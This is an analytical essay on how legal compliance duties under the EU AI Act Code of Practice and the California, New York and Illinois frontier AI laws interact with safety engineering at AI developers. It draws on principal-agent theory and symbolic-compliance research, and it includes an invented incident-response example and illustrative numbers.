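# How legal compliance functions affect engineering-level safety at AI developers

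## Compliance functions, safety engineering and the laws that bind AI developers

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, now have legal duties to assess their models' severe risks, document how they manage those risks, and report serious incidents. These duties already apply in the European Union and California, and will apply in New York and Illinois from 1 January 2027. Lawyers and compliance officers share the work with the engineers who test models and build safeguards. In the weeks before a release, a safety team has limited time to look for dangerous capabilities and repair weak safeguards, and it spends some of that time on documents the law requires. This work may reduce safety if the team tests less as a result, but it may also improve safety if writing the documents forces the company to notice what it hasn't tested.

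The European rules illustrate how much time and documentation compliance can take. Developers can voluntarily follow the EU's Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act, as the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) explains. Its Safety and Security chapter, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*, treats at least 20 business days as an appropriate period for most model evaluations. By the day of release, the company must also give the Commission's AI Office a "Model Report", which must justify in detail why the risks are acceptable, give all the evaluation results that bear on them, include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and describe every safety mitigation and its limitations. A company may submit the full report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office thinks it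 is acting in good faith and it supplies an interim version immediately. The drafters evidently expected that companies might not have enough time to finish the report while preparing the release.

### Two kinds of work

A company's compliance function is the lawyers, compliance officers and auditors whose job is to make sure the company meets its legal duties and can prove it. Their tasks include assembling the Model Report, filing incident reports before the deadline, and keeping records. The Code requires the company to keep documentation for each model for ten years after the model goes on the market.

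Engineering-level safety is technical work that changes how likely or how harmful a system's failures are. It includes building filters that block dangerous requests and securing the model's weights, the numerical parameters a thief would need to run a copy. It also includes red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find out how to make it misbehave, because the results can lead the company to fix something or hold back a release.

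The distinction between compliance work and safety engineering depends on the task, not on who does it. An engineer who describes a filter for a regulator is doing compliance work while doing so. Who carries out each duty varies by company. Some tasks belong to both categories. The Code requires model evaluations, but a careful developer would run many of them anyway. A serious incident report must include a root cause analysis covering any safeguards that failed. Engineers need that analysis, but not the accompanying form, to repair the fault.

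### Three possible effects

Displacement means that compliance work reduces the amount or quality of technical risk reduction. Suppose a team of ten has six weeks before a release, or 300 working days in total, and the required documents take 60 of them. Displacement occurs if those 60 days would otherwise have gone to testing and safeguards and nobody makes up the loss. The loss may be smaller than 60 days, because the company might hire people to write the documents, or the engineers might otherwise have spent part of that time making the product faster. Displacement can also occur without any loss of hours, if the team drifts towards the tests that are easiest to write up.

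The second possibility is that compliance improves safety engineering. An engineer who has to explain why a risk is acceptable may find that the explanation relies on a test from two models ago, and rerun it. A safety team that wants to delay a launch can cite a legal duty, when previously it had only its own opinion. Lawyers and scholars call it substantive compliance when a company meets a rule in a way that changes the underlying practice.

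Compliance work can also change nothing in practice. Compliance staff rewrite existing material in the form the regulator wants, and the model ships with the same safeguards it would have had anyway. This is called symbolic compliance when the company adopts policies, documents or offices that satisfy a rule without changing the practice the rule was meant to change. A more innocent explanation is that the company was already doing what the rule requires, which is plausible for frontier AI. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine sets of frontier AI rules by CSIS, a Washington research institute, found that the American proposals that became law were the modest ones that mirrored existing industry practice.

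A single company could show all of these at once, with better incident handling, thinner red-teaming and a security policy that nobody reads.

To tell them apart, researchers would need data on engineers' hours by task, before and after a duty took effect. They would also need to measure the quality of the work by the range of dangerous capabilities tested, how long the safeguards held against skilled attackers, and how quickly the company fixed the problems found in testing. The hardest part would be estimating what the company would have done without the law. The chairs of the Code's safety chapter assumed, in a statement reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, that only about 5 to 15 providers would fall under it. Many of the same companies fall under the American state laws, so there is no large group of similar but unregulated developers to compare them with. Counting disasters will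 not help either, because California's law concerns events that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage, and these will hopefully remain too rare for statistical analysis.

The number of documents a company produces is much easier to count, but it is a poor measure of how compliance affects safety engineering, because it rises whether compliance work displaces that engineering, improves it or has no effect on it. A long, detailed report may reflect thorough testing or only careful drafting. Incident reports are also ambiguous, since a rise in their number can mean more failures or better detection.

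Outside audits, in which people who did not do the work check that risk controls exist and function, provide only partial assurance. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, describes the annual audit that Illinois will require from 2028 as procedural, because the auditor checks whether the developer wrote, published and followed its own safety plan, "but not whether the models are safe". A clean audit would still be evidence against the crudest kind of symbolic compliance, in which a developer publishes a plan that no one follows. It would not show whether the tests in the plan were any good, or what the engineers gave up to document them.

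### Four kinds of rule

How much paper a law generates depends partly on what kind of rule it contains.

A prescriptive rule names the specific measure a company must take. The Code's security appendix contains some of these, such as a requirement that developers encrypt unreleased model weights with at least 256-bit security. A company may still use a different measure if it achieves the same objective, but must then justify the choice in its Model Report.

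A performance standard specifies the result but not the method. The Code's minimum level of security comes closest to one. It requires a developer to defend against at least two threats, insiders and outside attackers. The outside attackers are defined as roughly ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation, with attack infrastructure in place but no existing access to the company.

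Management-based regulation requires a company to write and follow its own plan for managing a risk. California's law is a clear example, since it requires a large developer to publish and follow a safety framework that describes how it will assess and limit severe risks from its models. This kind of rule relies on documents more than the others do, because the plan and the records are most of what the regulator can inspect.

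Liability after harm doesn't require the law to specify precautions in advance. If an AI model helped to plan an attack that took down a hospital's systems, the hospital might sue the developer, and a court would decide whether the developer had been careless. The other kinds of rule allow pre-harm enforcement, meaning penalties or orders for inadequate precautions before any harm occurs. For example, a California developer that breaks its own framework risks a fine even if nobody gets hurt.

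### What the laws require in December 2026

The dates, deadlines and fines below come mainly from METR's comparison of the laws. The European fine comes from Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), and the Illinois fine comes from an EIN Presswire press release, *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards*.

| Law | In force | Deadline for reporting an incident | Maximum fine |
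|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with the Code of Practice | Duties since 2 August 2025, enforcement since 2 August 2026 | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| California SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | 72 hours, or 24 hours for imminent risk | Similar to California's |
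| Illinois SB 315 | 1 January 2027, with framework and audits from 1 January 2028 | 72 hours, or 24 hours for imminent risk | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

In Europe, the strictest duties apply, with some exceptions, to companies whose models took more than 10^25 computing operations to train. A company that follows the Code writes a framework that defines measurable tiers of risk based on what a model can do. The company must cover four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. Before release, it tests the model against those tiers, adds a safety margin, and decides whether the risk is acceptable. If it is not, the company must add safeguards and reassess the model before going ahead.

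OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the Code, and xAI has signed only the safety chapter. Meta has not signed, as *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) noted just before enforcement began. Meta must still comply with the Act and show by other means that it does. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for laboratory staff, quotes Commission guidelines under which companies that have not signed may face more requests for information.

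Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models itself and restrict their access to the market, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). The Commission sent its first formal requests for information that month. Amendments have postponed the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, but enforcement against general-purpose models began on schedule.

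California's SB 53 puts its heaviest duties on "large frontier developers", which have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026) describes these duties. The companies must publish a framework, review it every year, and update it within 30 days of any material change. With each new or substantially modified model, they must publish a transparency report that summarises the assessments of catastrophic risk. They must also give employees an anonymous channel for raising concerns. METR's comparison adds that every three months they must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from using their models internally.

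New York's RAISE Act resembles California's law but requires a more detailed framework and faster incident reports. According to CSIS, an early version would have required third-party evaluation, but the legislature removed that requirement after fierce opposition. CSIS also found no whistleblower protections in the act.

Illinois brought back outside checking with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. It is the first state law to require independent annual audits. Published accounts differ on when its incident reporting and whistleblower protections take effect. National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* dates them to 2028, whereas METR, which cites the sections of the statute, dates only the framework and audit duties to that year.

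Congress has not passed a comparable law. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan circulated a draft that would have required published frameworks and audits every six months, with fines of up to $1 million per violation per day. It would also have put a three-year freeze on state laws about how companies build AI systems (Broadband Breakfast, *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*, 2026). By the end of November Trahan was reworking the FRONTIER Act, a bill she and Obernolte had written. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites reporting that the new version would override only state laws weaker than it, so the state duties may well survive.

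Most of this is management-based regulation. CSIS found the same four obligations in all nine texts it compared: write a safety framework, publish at least part of it, assess the risks, and reduce them. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, was more prescriptive and would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. CSIS found no such provision in the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York. SB 53 lists the topics a framework must cover, but the company decides what to promise under each. The Code is more demanding because it sets a minimum level of security and requires state-of-the-art evaluations, but the company still writes the criteria for acceptable risk.

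The laws' specific requirements are mostly about paperwork, such as how many days a company has to report, what the report must contain and how long to keep the file. The Code usually describes the technical work it requires only as "appropriate". A regulator can easily prove that a company missed a 15-day deadline, but needs experts and an argument to prove that a round of red-teaming was too shallow. A developer short of staff therefore has some reason to put the deadline first. The penalty for breaking its own framework works against this incentive, because it turns a written promise to run certain tests into a legal duty. But the company writes the promise and can limit its legal exposure by promising less.

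## How AI developers divide safety duties between lawyers and engineers

Most of what outsiders know about the division of duties at AI developers comes from company policies, legal texts and surveys, which record assigned roles rather than actual practice. A policy can name the executive who must approve a release, but readers can't tell from it how long that executive spent reviewing the evidence. The assignments still matter because they determine whose agreement a safety team needs before a launch and who must set aside other work to meet a regulator's deadline.

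### The four roles in the Code of Practice

Commitment 8 of the EU Code of Practice requires a company to assign four responsibilities for severe risks, from the board down to the teams that build the models. The Code also describes a default arrangement, and a company that adopts it is presumed to have assigned these responsibilities properly. Smaller companies may use a simpler version.

| Responsibility | What it involves | Default holder |
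|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Supervising how the company assesses and reduces risk | A board committee or an independent council |
| Ownership | Managing the risks, including the response to serious incidents | The executives who run research or products, and the managers under them |
| Support and monitoring | Helping the owners, checking their work and conducting risk assessments | At least one executive with no responsibility for research or products, such as a chief risk officer |
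| Assurance | Telling the board whether the whole process is adequate | A head of internal audit or similar, with outside auditors where appropriate |

The company must also give the people in these roles enough staff, money, information and computing power. Without computing power, a monitoring team can read the product team's test results but can't run its own tests.

Commitment 8 doesn't mention lawyers. They fit most naturally under support and monitoring, but that role also includes risk assessment, which takes people who know how to test a model. It seems a company could put either its general counsel or a head of safety in charge, provided that person doesn't also run research or products. The people who test models report to a lawyer if the general counsel is in charge, whereas under a head of safety, an engineer decides what to do with the lawyers' advice.

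### The three lines model

The Code's scheme closely resembles the "three lines" model, which banks use to divide risk management. The first line is the people whose business creates the risk, such as traders, and who must also manage it. The second line is risk managers and compliance officers, who advise the traders and challenge their decisions. The third line is internal audit, which reports to the board on whether the first two lines are doing their jobs. In the Code, ownership corresponds to the first line, support and monitoring to the second, and assurance to the third.

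*Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) describes how AI developers might divide risk management into three lines. Research leads and product managers would manage the risks of their own systems. A risk team and the legal and compliance team would support and challenge them. Internal auditors would check the first two lines. Research laboratories at the time usually had no internal audit team, so they would have needed to create one or give the job to at least one person.

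Schuett places lawyers in the second line if they only write opinions, but in the first, alongside the engineers, if they are responsible for making sure the company complies. This matters when something goes wrong, because a lawyer who made a decision can't credibly check it. Schuett also tentatively advised companies against giving second-line duties to their technical safety teams, because those teams rarely saw themselves as responsible for risk management. At least two frontier developers have since given technical staff much of the risk assessment work.

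Critics reviewed by Schuett argue that the second line often lacks the skill to challenge the first and sees only what the first line chooses to show it. Both problems seem likely to be worse in AI than in banking. A lawyer who reads a summary of a red-teaming exercise can check that it covers every risk in the company's policy, but will probably not notice if the testers stopped too early. Other critics say that the model is expensive, or that it creates a false sense of security by spreading responsibility among so many people that nobody is really responsible.

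It is not known whether the model reduces risk. Schuett found no high-quality study of the question, only studies of internal audit. One surveyed 37 heads of audit at multinational companies in Germany and found that managers of audited units perceived a larger fall in risk than managers of units without an audit. The sample was small, and the study measured perceived rather than actual risk. Even so, in a 2021 survey of audit chiefs in Austria, Germany and Switzerland, 96% of those at financial institutions said their institution had adopted the model. Schuett thinks it would probably uncover some risks that nobody at an AI company was managing, but he bases this on plausibility.

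### Who decides at each company

Anthropic's entry in the table below comes from the version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July. The entries for the other three companies come from the Future of Life Institute's late 2025 comparison of companies' safety frameworks with the Code. The information about Google DeepMind's councils in that comparison comes from an older version of the company's framework. These three companies may have changed their arrangements since.

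| Company | Who advises | Who approves | Who can overrule them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Staff across the company, and usually outside experts | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve in one type of case |
| OpenAI | The Safety Advisory Group | Company leadership | The board's Safety and Security Committee |
| Google DeepMind | The AGI Safety Council reviews how the company applies its framework | One or more councils, which may include the Trust & Compliance Council | No separate body named |
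| Meta | Research and product teams, and a multidisciplinary group if needed | A leadership team with unspecified members | No separate body named |

At Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, internal experts on each risk carry out the assessment and draft a Risk Report. Colleagues then look for weak methods and missing evidence. The report and their criticism go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the company's Responsible Scaling Policy. These two decide whether the assessment is good enough and what to do about the model, then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects some of the directors. If the company relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risk that other developers' models already pose, the board and the trust must approve the report.

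OpenAI separates advice from decisions more clearly than Anthropic does. For GPT-5, its Preparedness team compiled one report on test results and another on safeguards, and the Safety Advisory Group reviewed both. The group concluded that the reasoning version of the model had reached "High" capability, the level at which the company requires safeguards before release. Leadership could have rejected the group's recommendation, and the board committee could have reversed leadership's decision. On paper, then, a worried engineer at OpenAI can try to persuade a group that does not make the launch decision. At Anthropic, the engineer has to persuade the chief executive and one other person, although at least 200 employees see the unredacted report and any of them can complain.

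The Responsible Scaling Officer's wide powers include reviewing major contracts and making sure that Anthropic's policy gets enough resources. The policy doesn't bar the officer from also running research or products, although the Code's default would bar this for the monitoring role. To deal with conflicts of interest in complaints, the policy lets staff report a suspected breach to an executive who doesn't answer to the officer, and it requires that a complaint about the officer reach a member of the board.

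None of these procedures gives a company's lawyers a vote of their own. Google's Trust & Compliance Council is the only body in the table with compliance in its name, and Google's framework did not specify whether that council or another would approve a given plan. Lawyers may still strongly influence what others can read. Anthropic lists legal compliance among its reasons for redacting parts of a published Risk Report. It can also withhold material from outside reviewers when sharing it would endanger the company's legal rights, though it expects to do this rarely.

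Assurance is the least developed of the four roles. Anthropic commissions an outside review about once a year, but the review covers only whether the company followed its own procedures. OpenAI's framework required independent audits of security controls for its most capable models, while Meta's mentioned no audit. xAI has signed the Code's safety chapter, but its August 2025 framework named neither an auditor nor an oversight body. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, judged that the safety chapter goes far beyond current industry practice, and auditing is one of the clearest examples of that gap.

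When Schuett wrote in 2022, Microsoft had more of this structure than the research laboratories did. It already had internal auditors, and its ethics board, the Aether Committee, might have done some of the auditors' work if it were independent of management. But Schuett warned that auditors at large technology companies often neglected AI's risks to society because they usually focused on the business.

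### Legal duties and voluntary policy in separate documents

Anthropic now keeps much of its legal compliance in a document separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. It published this document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, on 19 December 2025. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reported that Anthropic was the first major AI company to explain how it would comply with California's SB 53. The framework covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, sabotage by AI systems and loss of control, and describes how the company protects its model weights and responds to incidents. In its announcement, Anthropic said that the framework was for complying with SB 53 and other regulation, and that the Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary. In a February 2026 post that also explained why it rewrote the voluntary policy, Anthropic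 (2026) cited the framework in connection with New York's law and the EU Code as well.

Anthropic's voluntary policy uses "catastrophic risk" in its ordinary sense. The company's compliance documents address statutory definitions of the term that are based on numbers of deaths or dollars of damage.

The split makes practical sense because SB 53 penalises a company for breaking its published framework, as Anthropic noted when it endorsed the bill. Lawyers therefore have reason to keep any goal the company might miss out of that document. Anthropic's voluntary policy has a separate roadmap of goals that are meant to be ambitious, which the company does not treat as firm commitments. The company has also revised the policy often, with five versions between February and July 2026 alone.

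Engineers might prefer a deadline set by company policy to one set by statute, because the company can change its own policy. Reviewing its own compliance, Anthropic (2026) found that in its policy's first year it had finished one round of model evaluations three days after the three-month deadline. The testers had used the time to get better at drawing out what the model could do, and the company reported that the results improved. Anthropic then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed testing. An outsider could fairly object that a company's rules do not constrain it much if it relaxes its deadlines after missing one. Anthropic also admitted in the review that some evaluations had lacked basic techniques for getting the best performance out of a model.

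A drawback of the split is that the state can enforce only the document the lawyers were comfortable signing, and even that enforcement is uncertain. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a paper from an advocacy group, points out that California has no systematic way to check whether companies keep their commitments, and must depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. If engineers work from the voluntary policy while lawyers maintain the legal one, the legal one could diverge from the company's practice unnoticed. That would be symbolic compliance, though not necessarily deliberate. Anthropic, however, describes much of the compliance framework as an evolution of practices it has followed for years. If so, the two documents may stay close because both are based on the same safeguards.

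Separate documents also mean more writing. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months and, when it launches a model, a "system card", which is a long account of the model's tests and behaviour. It has to write the legal reports as well, although these can reuse the evidence, and the Code allows a company to refer to information it has already given the AI Office. Samadi (2026) notes in *From Risk Framework to Public Claim* that OpenAI likewise has both a Frontier Governance Framework and a Preparedness Framework. A developer could at least cover its European and Californian duties in one document. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) does this for an imaginary company and includes a section on who is responsible for what.

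### Who runs AI governance at other companies

Lawyers and privacy officers have a much more prominent formal role at companies that mostly use AI than at companies that train frontier models. *AI Governance Profession Report 2025* (Fuelle and Sentinella, 2025) presents the results of a spring 2024 survey of more than 670 people in 45 countries and territories by the IAPP, an association for privacy professionals. The privacy team and the legal and compliance team each had the main responsibility for AI governance at 22% of organisations, compared with 17% for IT and 5% for security. The most senior person working on AI governance reported to the general counsel at 23% of organisations and to the chief technology officer at 6%.

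More recent surveys give mixed results. The IAPP's *When AI governance lands on privacy's desk* cites its 2025–26 salary survey, in which 68% of privacy professionals had taken on AI governance work. But Schellman (2026), a company that sells compliance audits, surveyed 525 American professionals who deploy, secure or govern AI, and 37% named the chief information officer or head of IT as the person ultimately accountable for AI risks. The results may differ mostly because the surveys asked different people different questions. An association of privacy professionals is likely to hear from organisations where privacy professionals do the work. A company can also have its lawyers run the AI governance programme while holding the head of IT accountable for failures.

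Fuelle and Sentinella conclude that privacy teams and ethics and compliance teams are better suited than IT to lead AI governance. Their main evidence is that 67% of respondents whose privacy team was in charge felt confident that they could comply with the EU AI Act, compared with 36% where IT was in charge. This is weak support, because feeling confident doesn't show that a company complies, let alone that its systems are safe. Privacy teams may prepare better, or they may just be more used to European regulation and find it less frightening. In the same survey, 49% of respondents named a poor understanding of AI and its underlying technology as an obstacle to their work.

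How these teams work may matter more than where they sit in the company. Companies commonly assess AI risk by adding questions to their existing privacy forms, according to Fuelle and Sentinella. Such a form will probably catch a system that processes personal data without permission, but it is a poor way to find out whether a model can help somebody build a weapon. At IBM, by contrast, the privacy office took on responsible AI and hired software specialists as well as lawyers, and the company placed compliance specialists inside its business units.

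Few of the organisations in these surveys can be frontier developers, since only a handful exist. The IAPP data contain one hint of how AI companies may differ. Of the organisations that ran AI governance from product development, 36% were hiring specialists for it, compared with 8% overall. Fuelle and Sentinella suggest that this could be because many of them are AI-focused companies.

The surveys also suggest that many organisations would struggle in an emergency. ISACA, an association for IT auditors and security staff, polled more than 3,400 professionals in 2026. According to IDM's *Most AI Initiatives miss Expected ROI*, 56% were unsure how long it would take to halt an AI system after a security incident, and 39% didn't know whether their organisation had a written process for doing so.

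### A worked example: an incident found on a Monday

Suppose a developer that follows the Code discovers on a Monday that criminals have used its model to break into a regional water company's computers. The European reporting rules in this example come from the Code.

Suppose an engineer who monitors misuse notices an account phrasing requests in a way that gets past the filter for hacking, and sees a water company's name in the logs. She posts this in a chat channel and adds that the filter may have been weak since an update last month. Other engineers want guesses like this in writing because they use them to decide where to look. A lawyer may ask her to stick to what she knows, or to send her suspicions to the legal team so that legal privilege might protect them, since a written guess about an old weakness would look bad in a lawsuit.

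The engineers then want to block the account and change the filter within the hour. The lawyers first want an exact copy of the logs and the old filter, because the company will have to reconstruct what happened and keep the records for at least five years. Both can be done if someone has already built a quick way to save the state of the system. Otherwise the attack continues while the copy is made. The positions could also be reversed. An investigator might want to leave the account open until evening to see who else is using the trick, and the lawyers would be alarmed at knowingly letting an attack continue.

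By the afternoon the lawyers are working out whether the developer must report. They need to know what kind of harm occurred, whether the model contributed to it, and when the developer found out. The model's contribution can be indirect, and a reasonable suspicion of it is enough. The kind of harm is harder to settle. The report is due on Wednesday if the attack caused a "serious and irreversible" disruption of critical infrastructure, or on Saturday if it was a serious cybersecurity breach. Whether the disruption is irreversible depends on the state of the water company's control systems, which nobody at the developer has seen.

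The time limit for reporting runs from when the company becomes aware that its model was involved. That could mean nine o'clock, when the engineer saw the name in the logs, or whenever the water company confirms the break-in. Engineers tend to want confirmation before they call something an incident. A cautious lawyer would count from nine o'clock and report on suspicion. A lawyer more worried about lawsuits might prefer to wait, and might press the engineer for a narrower conclusion than the engineer would otherwise draw. California has its own definition of a reportable incident, so the lawyers also have to assess the incident under that definition, and quickly if lives are at risk.

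On Tuesday they draft the report, which must cover the dates, the harm and the victim, the chain of events, the model's role, and what the company has done or plans to do. Most of this has to come from the engineers who are repairing the filter. If the only two people who understand the filter spend the afternoon explaining it to lawyers, the repair is half a day late. The Code helps somewhat, because it lets the company state that it doesn't have some of the information yet and leave the root cause analysis for a later report. A sensible company would have the lawyers work from the engineers' incident log and put their questions to one person.

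The engineers and lawyers may also disagree over which planned improvements to include in the report. An engineer may want to list every improvement the team hopes to make, while the lawyers will prefer to list only those the team is sure to finish, since the AI Office can ask about them later.

The company files on Wednesday to be safe. Under the Code's default arrangement, the head of research or products is responsible for the response, not the general counsel. That executive controls the engineers' time and can decide whether they spend the next hour filling in the form or working on the filter, but also has a commercial interest in the product.

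On Thursday the engineers choose a lasting repair. They can improve the filter, which sits outside the model, or retrain the model to refuse such requests. Suppose they think a retrained model would be harder for attackers to get around. Further training that materially changes a model's behavior can oblige the company to repeat its full risk assessment and update its Model Report before releasing the new version, so a cautious lawyer might recommend the filter. The engineers could reply that the duty applies when a change undermines the case that the model is acceptably safe, and that this change strengthens it. They may be right, but settling the question takes time, and meanwhile the filter is the easier choice. The attack itself may require an updated Model Report anyway, if the company's case for releasing the model relied on the filter working.

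Until the incident is resolved, the company must send the authorities a progress report at least every four weeks. A final report is due within 60 days of the resolution and must explain how the safeguard failed. The lawyers may want to close the case quickly, while the engineers may want to keep it open until they have searched for similar weaknesses. The reporting requirement could help the engineers, because a team busy with the next model might otherwise have blocked one phrasing and moved on. To explain the failure, someone has to find out what last month's update broke.

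## Theories of how compliance displaces or strengthens technical safety

In the water company example, a regulator can fine the developer for a late report much more easily than for a half-hearted search for similar weaknesses. Economists' standard model of rewarding or punishing only the measurable part of a job shows how compliance could displace safety work even if everyone means well. Sociologists of law worry more about symbolic compliance. The two theories suggest nearly opposite remedies, because the economists' model is a reason to be lenient about duties that are simple to check, while the sociologists blame vague laws that leave too much for companies to define.

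### The multitask model

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) models an employer who wants a worker to do several things but can measure only some of them. For example, if a school pays teachers by their pupils' test scores, teachers may spend more time on the basic skills tested and less on curiosity, creative thinking and writing. Opponents of such schemes said that a fixed salary would be better, and the model shows when they are right.

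The worker in the model divides attention among tasks, and each further hour is harder to give than the last. The employer pays a fixed wage plus a commission on whatever performance it can measure. The commission makes the worker try harder, but it also changes what the worker tries hard at. When there are two tasks and the employer can measure only task 1, the best commission on it is

α₁ = (B₁ − B₂·C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

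B₁ and B₂ are the value to the employer of a little more effort on each task. C₁₁ and C₂₂ describe how quickly each task becomes harder as the worker does more of it, and C₁₂ describes how much harder one task becomes as the worker does more of the other. When the measure is noisy (σ²) and the worker dislikes risk (r), the denominator is larger and the commission is smaller, because the worker's pay then depends partly on luck.

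The numerator matters more here. If the tasks compete for the same hours, C₁₂ is positive and the commission on the measured task should be smaller, especially when the unmeasured task is valuable. The best commission can even be negative. If the tasks help each other, C₁₂ is negative and the employer should pay a larger commission on the measured task.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also work through an extreme case in which a homeowner hires a contractor and can check whether the job finishes on time but can't measure the contractor's care. A careless job is worthless even if it finishes on time. The best contract then pays a fixed price with no bonus for punctuality, because even a small bonus would draw all of the contractor's attention to finishing on time. The proof assumes that, without extra pay, the contractor is content to work up to a certain number of hours and willing to divide them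 as the homeowner asks.

In AI safety law, fines for missed deadlines work roughly like a homeowner's bonus to a contractor for finishing on time. If a developer would otherwise investigate its models carefully, heavy fines for late paperwork could make safety worse by drawing effort away from that work. This holds only if the developer does useful safety work without being forced to. Many safety researchers probably do, but a company that loses customers with every week of delay may not, and without such fines it might do very little.

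Holmstrom and Milgrom also find that an employer should give easily measured tasks to one worker, with strong incentives, and hard-to-measure tasks to another. At an AI developer, compliance staff could be responsible for the deadlines while red-teamers kept their time for testing. This works less well when the tasks can't be separated. For example, only the engineers who understand a filter can explain to a regulator why it failed, so they will still have to do some of the paperwork.

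Employers who can't reward a task directly can also restrict whatever competes with it. Holmstrom and Milgrom explain many bureaucratic rules this way. A developer could, for instance, forbid managers from moving safety engineers onto product work in the weeks before a release.

### A worked example with invented numbers

Take a safety team with 100 hours before a release. It can spend *c* hours on tests that the law requires and *i* hours on open-ended investigation, in which engineers look for problems that nobody has listed yet. The risk it removes, in arbitrary units, is

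√c + 2√i

The square roots mean that each further hour on a task achieves less than the one before. The 2 means that investigation removes twice as much risk as testing for the same number of hours. These numbers are made up to show how the argument works.

Without a legal requirement, a sensible team divides its hours between investigation and testing so that the last hour spent on each removes the same amount of risk. Here, that means spending four times as many hours on investigation as on testing. Now suppose a law requires 60 hours of testing.

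| Situation | Hours of required tests | Hours of investigation | Risk removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team's own best split | 20 | 80 | 22.4 |
| 60-hour duty, same staff | 60 | 40 | 20.4 |
| 60-hour duty, 13.4 extra hours | 60 | 53.4 | 22.4 |
| 60-hour duty, 50 extra hours | 60 | 90 | 26.7 |

Without extra staff, the law makes the model about 9% less safe by this measure. The team runs three times as many tests, so an outsider who counted tests would see a large improvement. But the last hour of testing removes only about 0.06 units, whereas one more hour of investigation would have removed about 0.16.

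About 13 extra hours bring the team back to where it was before the law, and with 50 extra hours it does much better than that. It would do slightly better still, at 27.4 units, if it could divide all 150 hours as it liked, so the duty wastes some effort. But if the company would never have paid for the extra 50 hours without the law, that waste is small compared with the gain.

The result depends heavily on some of its assumptions. If testing and investigation were equally valuable, the best split would be 50/50 and the 60-hour duty would reduce the risk removed by less than 1%. The example also assumes that the tests don't help the investigation. If the test results helped engineers see where to look, and made each hour of investigation 16% more productive, the duty would cause no net loss in risk removed, even without extra staff. This is the case in Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula where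 the tasks help each other.

The example also makes the law look better than it should, because it counts all 60 hours as testing. If the team spent 20 of them writing up results, the total would fall to 19.0 units. But the example assumes the team already knew the best way to split its time between investigation and routine tests. A team that spent all 100 hours on investigation would remove 20 units, slightly fewer than it would under the law.

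The law is most likely to help at a company that did little safety work before. Suppose the company had spent only 20 hours on safety, divided in the best way, and removed 10 units of risk. The total rises to 15.7 if it keeps its 16 hours of investigation and takes the time for the tests from product work, but falls to 7.7 if it drops the investigation and only runs the tests. A company that previously spent less than 12 hours on safety gains even if it drops its investigation, because it did so little of it. The law could therefore reduce safety at a careful developer and increase it at a careless one.

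### Symbolic compliance

The multitask model assumes that the company really runs the tests. Lauren Edelman, a sociologist of law, studied how symbolic compliance can spread and win acceptance in court. *When organizations rule* (Edelman, Krieger and colleagues, 2011) calls this process "legal endogeneity" because the organisations that a law is meant to control help decide what the law means.

Their case is American employment discrimination law, which forbids discrimination in broad terms but doesn't tell employers which procedures to adopt. Employers therefore create their own, such as grievance procedures and policies against harassment. People within organisations, and eventually judges, come to treat these procedures as signs of fair and lawful management. When an employer accused of discrimination points to its grievance procedure, the judge takes the procedure's existence as evidence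 that the employer didn't discriminate, without asking whether it works. Other employers then have a good reason to copy the procedure.

Edelman and her co-authors tested this theory on a random sample of 1,024 federal court opinions from 1965 to 1999. They found that judges increasingly deferred to employers' procedures over the period. Judges were most likely to defer when the plaintiffs had little power and when the legal claim depended on something inside the organisation that a judge couldn't observe. Because the opinions show how judges reasoned, they are strong evidence for the last step of the theory. They are weaker evidence about how well each employer's procedure worked, since a judge who accepts a procedure too readily may sometimes be accepting a good one.

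Edelman developed the theory further in her book *Working Law* (2016). Two essays about the book accept much of its argument but allow that some procedures may help. *Political Economy and Working Law* (2019) argues that managers do not always cause harm when they rework a law's requirements. *Structure, Agency, and Working Law* (2019) asks when symbolic structures might be effective. That question still matters for AI because a procedure adopted for show can acquire staff who take it seriously.

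Frontier AI law has several of the features Edelman describes. The Code of Practice often requires only "appropriate" measures. Developers published safety frameworks first, and lawmakers then required them. A judge can't see how good a company's red-teaming is. A court or regulator deciding whether a developer was careful could easily give too much weight to a long framework, a named safety officer and a completed audit.

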